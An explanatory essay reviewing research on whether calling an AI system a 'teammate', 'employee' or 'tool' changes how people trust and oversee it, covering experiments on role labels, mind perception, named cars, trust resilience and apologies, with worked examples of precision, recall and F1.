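# Does calling an AI a teammate change how humans oversee it?

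## What "teammate" means and what oversight consists of

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and partly autonomous systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Armed forces use the phrase most; academic researchers use "human-autonomy", "human-agent" or "human-AI" teams for much the same thing. Researchers began asking in the 1990s whether people would accept a computer as a team member, and by 2025 software companies were selling products under names such as "AI Teammates". The people who work with these systems usually still have to oversee them. They watch what the system does, find its errors, correct or stop it, and are responsible for the result.

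An experiment with finance managers shows why the name might matter. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers budget documents to sign off and varied what they were told about who had drafted them. Some read that they had used an AI tool, which they had only recently started using. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart. A comparison group read nearly the same description of Alex, a human recruit. All the managers received identical documents, including the same errors planted by the researchers.

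The introductions give the manager different roles, although a manager who cared only about the numbers would check both AI versions equally hard. With the tool, the manager is the author, and approving the draft is a bit like signing off one's own spreadsheet. With ALEX-3, the manager is a supervisor reviewing a subordinate's work, and it is natural to hold whoever made a mistake responsible for it. Wiles and colleagues expected this to affect how carefully managers check, whether they ask for a further review, and whom they hold responsible.

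### The labels, and what comes with them

Role labels such as "tool" and "employee" are the words an organisation or product uses for an AI system's place in the work. A "tool" is an input, and the person using it remains the author and owner of the output. "Support" suggests a system that gives information or advice to people who then decide, as decision-support software does. A "teammate" has its own part in a shared task and roughly equal standing with the people around it. "Coworker", which several companies prefer, has the same meaning here. "Employee" adds a hierarchy, with a job description and a manager. Wiles and colleagues reserve "AI employee" for an agent to which an organisation has given a standardised role, for instance with access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. They add that the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that a person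 operates directly.

So the labels do not form a scale of capability, and a company can change a product's label without changing the software. In practice, though, teammate framing, meaning any presentation of an AI system as a member of the team, tends to combine the word "teammate" with the way the system behaves and a formal place in the organisation.

The ALEX-3 introduction bundles the word "employee" with a name, six months' tenure, a reporting line and a spot on the chart, while the tool in the other version is anonymous and new. If the two groups of managers behave differently, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word from the effects of the other details. Outside the laboratory, 23% of the 1,261 managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed work in organisations that list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, and this formal place may alter how people hear the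 word.

Behaviour can vary just as widely under one label. In the experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant monitored four agent "teammates" that spotted objects for a mission map, and the researchers varied how much the agents did on their own. In the manual setting, the agent detected an object and the human decided whether it was friendly, neutral or an enemy. In the advice setting, the agent suggested an answer. Under "consent", the agent marked the target and the human confirmed or changed the mark. Under "veto", the agent marked the target and the human could review the decision and change it. The difference between consent and veto matters for oversight when the human is distracted, because the work waits under consent but the agent's decision stands under veto.

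### How researchers define an AI teammate

Researchers have mainly defined an AI teammate either by what the human perceives or by what the machine can do.

In 2018, Wynne and Lyons proposed a concept based on perception, which they called autonomous agent teammate-likeness. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, quote it as the extent to which a human operator sees an intelligent agent as a "highly altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronized agentic teammate" rather than a mere instrument. The underlying model has six factors: agency (the capability and authority to act), benevolence, interdependence, richness of communication, synchrony, and a focus on the team. Teammate-likeness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the operator's perception. When researchers asked workers about technologies the workers considered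 intelligent, about a third regarded the technology as a teammate.

In their 2022 review of 76 empirical studies, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues set a threshold for counting a machine as a teammate. McNeese summarises the criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. Two or more members must work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with a unique role and "a significant degree of agency". The review uses a ten-level scale of automation to judge that agency. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. An agent qualifies from level 5, where it proposes a course of action and carries it out once a person approves. On this view, software that only narrows down the options or suggests one is a tool, even if its owner calls it a teammate.

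The two approaches can classify the same machine differently. Lyons and colleagues mention Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, which draws strong social responses from people but has little or no autonomy. An automated warehouse cart may choose its own goals and steer around the staff even if nobody feels a social bond with it. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object to the automation scale for other reasons. They argue that it is too coarse for complex interactions between people and machines, and that the emphasis on technical capability draws attention away from the mutual support that defines a team.

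An example from Lyons and colleagues also shows a tension in this literature between teaming and oversight. A pilot readily trusts an autopilot with his life because it performs a rigid function that he can easily verify. The same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced his human wingman on a dangerous mission, because he would have to cede control in the belief that the drone would look after him. Lyons and colleagues argue that for such a partnership to run smoothly, the human has to attribute humanness and benevolence to the machine. Otherwise, they say, the result is "continual dysfunctional monitoring and second guessing". That may well be right for a wingman in combat, but a manager's job in approving a budget includes a fair amount of monitoring and second guessing.

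How far findings from one setting apply to the other is uncertain. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as how much team members depend on each other, who leads and how long the team lasts, and identified five distinct types of human-AI team. In one study, a human and an AI used facial recognition to admit people to a restricted building. In another, two humans and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission and took photographs. Hughes and Habli found that the two studies had little in common apart from the presence of an AI, and they doubt that current definitions would help anyone tell an AI teammate from an AI tool.

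### From a laboratory question to a product name

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) brought attention to the question with an experiment. It asked 56 students to rank twelve items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by their value for survival in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer that had its own ranking, and ranked them again.

The researchers varied two things independently. Half of the students were told they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with a teammate, the "blue computer"; the other half were told they were "blue individuals" who would work with a "green computer". Separately, half were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half that the researchers would judge them only on their own work. The first manipulation is close to a pure role label. In the second, the shared evaluation creates interdependence,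 because the student's result depends on the computer's.

The label had no detectable effect. Students on the blue team felt no more like part of a team than the others (F = 0.88), and they moved their rankings no closer to the computer's (F = 0.23). Shared evaluation had a large effect on both measures (F = 12.46 and F = 10.80, each significant at the 0.001 level). Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation also rated its information as better and friendlier, although the computer gave everyone the same information.

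The shift in the rankings is worrying for oversight because students who felt interdependent with the computer deferred to it more, even though it had no expertise. Its ranking was a systematic rearrangement of the student's own, so an item the student put second came out fifth. The experiment may have missed a modest effect of the team label, since it had only about 28 students on each side, though Nass and colleagues argue that a lack of statistical power does not explain the null result. They also suggest that a team name might work only where it leads people to feel interdependent. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Rix reviewed 31 studies in 2022, including the 1996 experiment, and concluded that team labels such as "red" and "blue" worked only when another team was present. Rix attributes the perception of a machine as a teammate to the team setting, a sense of shared identity and the machine's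 own collaborative behaviour.

Companies have since adopted the term. Asana (2025), which makes software for managing work, announced "AI Teammates" in September 2025 and described them by job title: a Campaign Strategist who drafts briefs, an IT Ticketing Specialist and a Bug Investigator. Its chief executive, Dan Rogers, said in the announcement that "autonomy is the wrong goal", which seems at odds with a research definition that requires a teammate to be autonomous. By June 2026 the company had a new generation of AI teammates and a wider suite for "human-agent teams", according to SiliconANGLE's *Asana launches AI-powered products to help organizations manage human and agent work* (2026).

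OpenAI (2026) went further in describing AI as staff when it launched its Frontier platform in February. Teams can use Frontier to "hire AI coworkers", which receive onboarding, feedback, an identity and permissions, as new staff would. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) likens using the product to "leaving messages for a coworker", and a few paragraphs later, in a passage about risks, calls it "a more advanced tool". The switch is probably innocent, but it means the text uses "coworker" to describe convenience and "tool" when asking the user to be careful.

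All three companies describe human controls alongside the friendly name. Whether the name itself helps is disputed. In Hoffa's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson says research has not yet shown a benefit.

### Four acts of oversight

Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary AI employee, Heath Ledger, that handles accounts payable at a mid-sized firm. It reads each incoming invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a short approval memo that notes any discrepancy. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run on its own, but only a human manager can release the money. That manager is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output before anyone uses it. The reviewer's job consists of four acts.

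The reviewer has to *monitor* the system closely enough to know what it is doing. Here that would mean reading the memos, opening some of the invoices behind them, and sampling the routine cases that no one would otherwise see. Product design can make this easier or harder. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* promises a view of every file the system opens and every choice it makes, and also promises that the user can close the laptop and come back to finished work. A user who leaves the system to work alone gets little from that view without going back over the steps afterward. Asana's *Introducing AI Teammates* advertises that anyone on the team can review and redirect the agent, but this does not settle who must do so.

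To *detect* is to recognise that a particular output is wrong, for example because the memo cites the wrong purchase order. Detecting an error takes knowledge of the subject as well as attention.

Then the reviewer has to *intervene*, by correcting the output, rejecting it or stopping the system. Intervention also includes escalation, where the reviewer passes the work to another person for further review before signing it off. The reviewer needs authority to intervene and an understanding of the situation, and good automation tends to erode that understanding. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the "automation conundrum", a term from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over when they must.

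Finally, somebody has to *answer for the result*. Perceived accountability concerns whom people blame, and they may blame the system. One manager told Wiles and colleagues, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Enforceable accountability concerns whom an employer, a regulator or a court can sanction, and none of them can sanction an AI system. If an invoice goes out twice, either the firm or the manager who released the money faces the consequences.

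Success in one act of oversight can mask failure in another. A reviewer may read every memo but miss the errors, or notice an error but let it through because the payment run closes at five. Escalation is also ambiguous, since reviewers may escalate because they rightly recognize their own limits or because they want someone else to do the checking.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Detection is the easiest of the four acts to measure, provided the researcher knows where the errors are. Suppose a document contains 10 errors and a reviewer flags 6 items, of which 4 are real errors and 2 are false alarms.

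Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches: 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors: 4 out of 6, or 0.67. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't get a high score by flagging every line when few lines have errors. A reviewer who flagged every line of a 200-line document with 10 errors would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.53, but F1 is about 0.10.

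Two reviewers can also have similar F1 scores but miss very different numbers of errors. If a second reviewer of the first document flags 20 items, 8 of them real errors, recall doubles to 0.80, precision falls to 0.40, and F1 is 0.53, hardly different from before. Yet this reviewer missed 2 errors, compared with 6 for the first reviewer. Recall should be examined separately when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a payment or a drug dose. Wiles and colleagues use F1 as their main measure of review quality, calculated across all the documents a manager reviewed, and also examine precision and recall separately.

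A role label can change these numbers only through the reviewer, because the errors are in the document whatever the system is called. The label may lead the reviewer to believe, for example, that the system is competent or that the organisation vouches for it. That belief may change how much effort the reviewer puts into checking, which affects how many errors they catch. People then have to decide who was responsible for the errors that got through. Any of these steps may fail to affect the next. A manager might think highly of ALEX-3 and still check its budgets just as hard, out of habit or because a bonus depends on them, and extra effort does not help a reviewer who cannot recognise a wrong figure.

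Responsibility comes last in this sequence, but it can also affect the first step. Wiles and colleagues build on research by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that people scrutinise information more closely when they expect others to evaluate their judgement. A manager who already feels that ALEX-3 will be responsible for any mistakes has less reason to open the spreadsheet.

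## How the label changes what people believe about the system

A label like "AI employee" can affect how carefully a manager checks a budget only if it first changes what the manager thinks about the system that drafted the budget. Psychologists who study role labels have concentrated on mind perception, the extent to which people attribute mental states to something. Its two parts are perceived agency (the ability to set goals, think strategically and act on reasons) and perceived conscious experience (the ability to sense and feel, for instance to be in pain or to sympathise with a colleague).

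Mind perception is narrower than anthropomorphism, which covers any human characteristic, including a face or a voice. It also differs from a judgement of quality, since people may find an AI grammar checker very reliable without thinking it has goals of its own.

Most people initially attribute little mental capacity to AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants, and thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Because these estimates are so low, a word like "teammate" could raise them considerably.

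### Why "teammate" might suggest a mind

In *What's in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) explain how the label could change what people believe about an AI. They note that researchers' definitions of an AI teammate tend to assume it has a mind. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues require agency, for example, and Wynne and Lyons include benevolence. If ordinary people share that assumption, someone who hears a machine called a teammate may conclude that it has something like a mind.

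Harris-Watson and colleagues studied how perceiving a mind in an AI affects people's acceptance of it. They measured acceptance partly by asking how useful the AI seemed, how easy it would be to interact with and whether people intended to interact with it. They also measured cognitive trust, which is a judgement that someone is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which is a belief that someone cares about you. They expected perceived agency to raise cognitive trust and the three usage ratings, and perceived conscious experience to raise affective trust.

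They expected people to find an agentic system useful partly because it saves them effort by managing tasks without extensive supervision. A manager who likes ALEX-3 for that reason may already be planning to supervise it less. Higher acceptance helps a company that wants its staff to adopt a system, but it may also make those staff less likely to catch the system's errors.

### What happened when only the label changed

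The first of the three studies in *What's in a Name?* surveyed 751 employees in the United States who used AI at least once a week. Each thought of one AI system they worked with and rated how much they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw the system more as a teammate also perceived more agency and conscious experience in it, and these links were stronger than the corresponding links for "tool". Employees who perceived more agency also found the system more useful, easier to use and more deserving of cognitive trust.

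A survey like this can't show which belief came first. An employee might think the system has a mind because the company calls it a teammate, or might start to think of it as a teammate after months of finding it clever.

The second study therefore assigned the label at random. The researchers asked 485 undergraduates to imagine a human or an AI joining their team, described as either a "teammate" or "support". They avoided "tool" because people don't generally use it for human workers. On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Ratings of the AI's conscious experience were low under both labels, at 2.73 and 2.56, and did not differ significantly.

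The label had no effect on how students saw the human newcomer, whose agency they rated at 5.87 on average. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that people are less sure what an AI can do than what a person can do, so a label affects their first impression of an AI more. If this is right, experience with a particular system should weaken the label's effect, because users could judge the system by what they had seen it do.

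In the third study, 505 students read about an AI that joined their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". With this sharper contrast, the "teammate" label led students to see more agency and conscious experience in the AI. It also raised cognitive trust by 0.15 points through perceived agency, and affective trust by 0.13 points through perceived conscious experience.

The label's effects in these experiments are real but modest, although Harris-Watson told Hoffa that even small shifts in framing can have "really dramatic impacts" on how people respond. The effects may also be larger than they would be in an ordinary office, because the researchers excluded nearly half of the students in each experiment for failing checks on their attention or their understanding of the scenario. Excluding them makes sense for learning what a label does to people who notice it, but many employees will only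 skim the email that introduces their new AI teammate.

### How a label can raise and lower acceptance at once

The results for usefulness, ease of interaction and intent to interact are harder to interpret. The "teammate" label raised all three through perceived agency, but in the same analysis it also had a negative effect that did not pass through either part of mind perception.

| Outcome in the third study | Effect through perceived agency | Direct effect of "teammate" |
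|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intent to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The label's effect through perceived agency is the change it makes in perceived agency multiplied by the change in rated usefulness that goes with each extra point of agency. If, to use invented numbers, "teammate" raised perceived agency by 0.25 points and each extra point went with 0.40 more points of usefulness, this effect would be 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 points. The direct effect is the difference in usefulness ratings between students who saw different labels but attributed the same amount of agency and conscious experience to the AI. Among such students, those who read "teammate" rated the AI 0.27 points less useful.

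It is tempting to add the two columns and call the result the overall effect. However, the model has a third path, through conscious experience:

total effect = direct effect + effect through agency + effect through conscious experience

For usefulness, the first two terms add up to −0.17, so the total would be zero if the path through conscious experience contributed +0.17. That path would have to contribute +0.33 to bring the total to zero for ease of interaction, and +0.22 for intent. A researcher who compared only the two groups' average ratings would then conclude that the label made no difference, even though it was both raising and lowering ratings. Statisticians call this pattern inconsistent mediation.

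Something similar seems to have happened here. For two of the three outcomes, the simple correlation between the label and the rating was not significant, and the negative effect appeared only once the researchers accounted for mind perception. So this experiment gives a company little reason to expect that renaming its tool a teammate will encourage people to use it.

Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word "teammate" may put people off by making them feel threatened or worried about their jobs, but they did not measure either feeling. They also did not find the label's negative direct effect consistently across their studies.

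The results could also reflect differences in students' enthusiasm for AI. The researchers assigned the label at random, but not the students' beliefs about agency. Some students were presumably keener on AI from the start and inclined to rate it highly on everything. A student who sees a lot of agency in a "tool" does so without encouragement from the label, and is therefore more likely to be an enthusiast than one who sees the same agency in a "teammate". Comparing the two would make "teammate" look less useful than it is. This would exaggerate both the positive and negative paths while leaving the total unchanged. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the label changes mind perception, but weaker evidence that mind perception changes acceptance.

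### People often don't adopt the role they are told about

Harris-Watson and colleagues distinguish role presentation, which is how an organisation introduces the system, from role perception, which is what its users believe it to be. Companies control the presentation, but it is the perception that could influence a reviewer, and it can be hard to change.

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs about an AI with more than a single word. Their 217 participants imagined a day's work in recruiting or science with an assistant. About 150 read about an AI, either a tool version in which the collaboration was rather mechanical or a teammate version in which the AI was more communicative and proactive. The rest read about a human assistant.

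Describing the AI as a teammate instead of a tool made almost no difference to how people saw it. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), people who read the tool version gave the AI an average of 27.67, and those who read the teammate version gave it 30.60 (p = 0.416). On a separate question, both groups strongly agreed that the AI was a tool, with averages of 4.57 and 4.48 out of 5. Hoffmann and colleagues think their scenarios may have been too similar, or too weak to change people's existing beliefs about what AI is.

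People who saw the AI as more of a teammate reported more team cohesion, meaning a sense of belonging together and a willingness to work toward common goals (a correlation of 0.80), and they trusted the AI more (0.60). I would not rely heavily on the first correlation, because it is so high that the two questionnaires may be measuring much the same thing.

 

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that overlap. They also chose these hypotheses after seeing that the scenarios had not worked as planned, so the correlations are a starting point for further research rather than a test of the hypotheses.

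They also found that ratings of a system as a tool and as a teammate were only weakly opposed, with a correlation of −0.21, so some people evidently regarded the same system as both. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a game with a similar result. Players decided how much to contribute to a common pool, either in a group with one member labelled as an AI or, for comparison, in a group of only humans. Players in the AI groups described the AI as trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but still saw its role as more like a tool's than a teammate's.

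A system's autonomy might make people feel that they are in a team, which a label often fails to do. In *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) tested this by presenting the same 94 participants with agents that had no autonomy, partial autonomy and high autonomy. With partial autonomy rather than none, people felt that their tasks depended more on each other and that the agent had a more distinct role. They also identified more with the team and saw the agent more as a member of it. None of these measures differed between partial and high autonomy. Müller and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U, but a curve that rises and then levels off fits the results just as well.

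Participants' comments suggested that other things mattered once an agent had some autonomy, especially collaboration, communication and humanlike cues. This fits the 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which students felt part of a team when they shared an evaluation, but not when they only shared a team name. Feeling part of a team is therefore a poor guide to how much control a person has given up. People may feel this equally with an agent that acts alone and one that waits for approval, even though the first may need much closer monitoring.

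### Does the label make people trust the system more?

Imagining an AI colleague is different from working with one. *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) studied 778 people who worked online with a commercially available language model in real time, on work in which each side depended on the other. The study presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate.

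People trusted the "teammate" significantly more, and their conversations with it were more positive in sentiment. This is the best evidence that a system's presentation can affect trust during real work. Only the presentation varied, not the software, so the extra trust did not come from a better model, although friendlier messages may have drawn somewhat different replies from it. People's previous experience with AI still predicted how they saw their AI teammate, so the label did not override everything they already believed.

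Earlier work by some of the same researchers found less favorable effects of the label. In *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2024) asked people about AI systems they had not yet worked with. Calling the system a tool rather than a teammate slightly improved people's sense of job security and their willingness to adopt it. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite earlier work by Flathmann as evidence that the word "teammate" can cause discomfort.

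The two sets of results can be reconciled, because people can trust a system to do good work and be uneasy about it for that reason. In the 2024 research, people accepted an AI teammate with an equal share of responsibility for the task, but their sense of job security generally fell as its responsibility grew. Timing may also matter, because someone who has only read about an AI teammate has little to think about except what it might mean for their job, while someone halfway through a task with a capable model can see what it does.

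The 2024 research also found that people minded an AI's greater responsibility less when they were told that coworkers had endorsed its abilities and that their own past experience had confirmed them. ALEX-3's six months with the team may similarly reassure managers.

People who see more of a mind in a system do not always trust it more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, but they trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video did (averages of 4.31 and 4.77). Compared with no video, the tool video also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

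Companion and teammate are different roles, and people may well expect sympathy from a companion and accuracy from a teammate. That would fit the distinction between affective and cognitive trust. Still, the result is a problem for any simple explanation in which a friendlier role leads people to attribute a richer mind to the system and therefore to trust its work more.

Earlier research looked at humanlike wording in general, without a role label. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for 16 fictional products, such as a legal adviser and a shopping assistant. Each product had a plain description and a humanlike one, which described the software with verbs such as "know", "decide" and "tell". The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one described plainly and the other in humanlike terms, and chose the product they would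 be more likely to trust or the one they expected to give better output.

Overall, the wording made no significant difference. When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the humanlike description 2,544 times (51%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49%). But the effect varied by product. Humanlike wording helped the recommender systems and personal assistants, while in one pair of legal products it helped JurisDecide and hurt Judy.

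Inie and colleagues then repeated the survey with different kinds of humanlike language for each type of product. The personal assistants still did better with a humanlike description, which suggests that the type of product mattered more than the particular verbs. However, participants had to choose one product from each pair, and some explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one that seemed less bad. Their choices therefore show which product they preferred but provide little evidence of how far they would rely on it.

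### None of these studies measured oversight

No participant in this research had to find a planted error, decide whether to escalate a document or take responsibility for signing it off. The three studies by Harris-Watson and colleagues measured attitudes, and the two that were experiments also measured intentions. The studies by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues measured how people perceived the AI and the team, as did the 2024 research by Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, which measured this before people interacted with the AI. The video study measured beliefs, trust and confidence. Inie and colleagues recorded choices between products that did not exist.

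Two of the experiments measured behaviour, but neither measured whether people checked the AI's work. One recorded how much players contributed in the cooperation game, and in the other, Flathmann and colleagues analysed the sentiment of people's conversations with the language model. Someone can write politely to an AI teammate and still verify every figure it produces, as people do with human colleagues whose work they review.

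Higher trust may lead a reviewer to check less, but whether that makes oversight worse depends on how often the system is wrong. If a reviewer starts out distrusting a system that rarely makes mistakes, a label that raises their trust could bring it closer to the system's actual reliability and free up time for documents that need more attention. If the system is wrong one time in ten, the same increase in trust could do a lot of harm. A trust questionnaire gives the same score in both cases, so the score alone can't show whether oversight got worse.

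## How names, voice and humanlike manner affect trust

People usually see a role label once, in an announcement or on an organisational chart, but they encounter a system's name, voice or friendly manner every time they use it. These cues don't have to match the label. A company can call its software a tool and still give it a woman's name and have it apologise for its mistakes.

Most early research on names, voice and humanlike manner measured how much people trusted a machine. Some later experiments come closer to measuring oversight, because researchers planted wrong answers and counted how many people accepted them.

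### Why people see a person in a machine

People anthropomorphise some things more than others. They scold printers, for example, more than staplers. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain this difference.

One factor in anthropomorphism is elicited agent knowledge. People know a great deal about human beings and apply this knowledge to other things when something brings it to mind. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley describes this process as automatic and says that human features such as eyes or a voice can trigger it. Another factor is effectance motivation, the wish to understand how something behaves. For example, thinking of a printer as stubborn gives someone a theory of what it will do next. The last is sociality motivation, the desire for contact with others, which leads people to anthropomorphise more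 when they feel disconnected from other people.

A designer controls the cues but has much less control over the user's need for an explanation or for company. The same named assistant may therefore seem like a colleague to someone who works alone with software they find baffling, and like ordinary software to an engineer in a busy office. The theory also implies that people may be more inclined to see a system as a colleague when it is hard to predict, because that is when they have most reason to look for an explanation. Such a system is also likely to need the most careful checking.

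### A car called Iris

The best-known test of these cues is a driving simulator experiment with 100 people, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). One group drove an ordinary car. Another had an autonomous car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and suggested when to use them. A third group had the same autonomous car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female, and replaced the experimenter's explanations with a recorded human voice that followed nearly the same script.

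The drivers rated the car after a course that took about six minutes. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed this collision to be almost unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They recorded each driver's heart rate and asked 42 students to rate how startled the drivers looked on video. They treated a calmer reaction as a sign of trust.

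On a combined measure, people trusted Iris, the autonomous car with a name and voice, more than the unnamed autonomous car, by 0.48 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The difference was larger in their physical reactions, at 0.68 standard deviations, but their reported trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). People who drove the unnamed autonomous car reported more trust than those who drove the ordinary car, by 0.98 standard deviations. The car's ability to drive itself therefore affected reported trust much more than its name and voice did.

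A calm reaction to an unavoidable crash is hard to interpret as evidence about oversight, because the driver has not overlooked anything. Waytz and colleagues also measured how long drivers looked away from the simulator, which is closer to monitoring. People in both autonomous cars looked away less than 3% of the time, so any difference between the cars was small. Their attention might have wandered more on a drive of several hours, but this experiment gives no evidence that people watched Iris less carefully.

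The researchers attributed the extra trust to people seeing a humanlike mind in the car. To measure this, they asked people how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what would happen next and plan a route. A driver could rate a car with good sensors and navigation software highly on all of these without thinking it had a mind. The name and voice may instead have increased trust by making the car seem like a better product.

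Drivers of Iris also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash than drivers of the unnamed autonomous car did (by 0.44 standard deviations). Waytz and colleagues suggest that a competent driver looks less responsible when someone else causes an accident. They could not test what would happen if the car's own driver were clearly at fault.

### Trust that survives mistakes

Reviewers learn a lot about a system from its errors if they revise their opinion of it when they find one. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. As the advice gradually became less reliable, participants' trust fell less when the agent was more humanlike. The researchers called this trust resilience, and found that it was stronger when participants faced more uncertainty.

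The value of resilience, like that of trust in general, depends on how good the system is. Suppose a clerk working alone processes 80 out of 100 invoices correctly, while an AI assistant gets 95 right. A clerk whose trust is resilient keeps using the assistant after its first mistake, and gets 15 more invoices per hundred right than one who abandons it. But if a supplier changes its invoice format and the assistant's accuracy falls to 60%, a clerk who keeps accepting its work gets 20 fewer invoices per hundred right than one working alone.

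A single mistake doesn't tell the clerk which situation they are in, but a run of mistakes does. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors in 10 invoices is:

P(*k* errors) = C(10, *k*) × e^*k* × (1 − e)^(10 − *k*)

Here *e* is the error rate and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* invoices from 10. The chance of exactly one error is about 32% if the assistant is 95% accurate and 4% if it is 60% accurate. The chance of exactly three errors is about 1% at 95% accuracy and 21% at 60%. If both accuracies seemed equally likely at first, one error in ten makes 95% about eight times as likely as 60%, while three errors make 60% about twenty times as likely as 95%. The clerk should therefore forgive the first error but become suspicious by the third, and a humanlike manner does harm if it leads the clerk to forgive the third as well.

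This problem is worse when people are uncertain. A clerk who can easily tell that an invoice is wrong has little need to rely on an impression of the assistant, but when the clerk can't tell, a humanlike manner may have more influence.

Resilience may not be a general effect, though. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate it with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence of resilience for any of them. The task differed from the original, so this result doesn't refute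 the earlier finding, but it makes it less safe to assume that a face or a human voice protects trust in every setting.

### What an apology is worth to a reviewer

A system's behavior after an error may affect trust more than its appearance does. When de Visser and colleagues had the agents try to repair trust as a person might, the differences between the computer, avatar and human largely disappeared.

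*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six parts that an apology can include: an expression of regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise not to repeat the mistake and a request for forgiveness. In an experiment by Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, an intelligent agent rebuilt trust most effectively when it both expressed regret and explained what had happened.

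Some parts of an apology are more useful to a reviewer than others. If an assistant correctly explains that it read the day as the month, the reviewer knows to check the other dates. Saying "sorry" doesn't help the reviewer find errors. A promise to do better is useful only if somebody has fixed the fault, and software can produce the promise either way. An apology that mainly expresses regret can therefore restore trust without giving the reviewer any reason to expect fewer errors.

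The effect of humanlike cues on forgiveness can also be small. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, people regained more trust after a failure in a humanlike AI doctor than in one without humanlike features (average ratings of 4.03 and 3.72), but the humanlike features accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in ratings. People also regained slightly more trust when the AI doctor blamed itself for the failure than when it blamed an outside cause (3.99 and 3.77).

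### When a human appearance makes little difference

Humanlike cues sometimes fail even to make a machine seem more human. In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) asked 180 people online to solve the six-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 63 moves, by following a robot's movements in a video. Half saw Pepper, a robot with a head, arms and hands, and half saw Panda, an industrial robot arm.

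The researchers separately varied how they introduced the robot. Some participants read about "Charlie", who had lived in the lab for a few years, liked helping people and had recently enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. Others read about its cameras, infrared sensors and degrees of freedom.

The story about Charlie did not make the robot's abilities seem significantly more human (p = 0.389), so it is a weak test of how people respond to a robot they see as humanlike. Pepper's body did make the robot's abilities seem significantly more human. Yet participants in every group rated their robot as more of a tool than a team member, even though the task required them to work with it. Neither the story (p = 0.993) nor the robot's appearance (p = 0.093) significantly changed this rating.

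Appearance did affect how competent the robots seemed, but in the opposite direction from what the Iris experiment might suggest. Participants rated the industrial arm's competence at 78 out of 100 and the humanlike Pepper's at 69. Schömbs and colleagues had predicted this, expecting human features to make a robot seem more likeable but less capable. A robot arm looks suited to moving disks. If people judge competence partly by whether a machine looks suited to its job, a human face could make a receptionist robot seem more competent and a welding robot less so.

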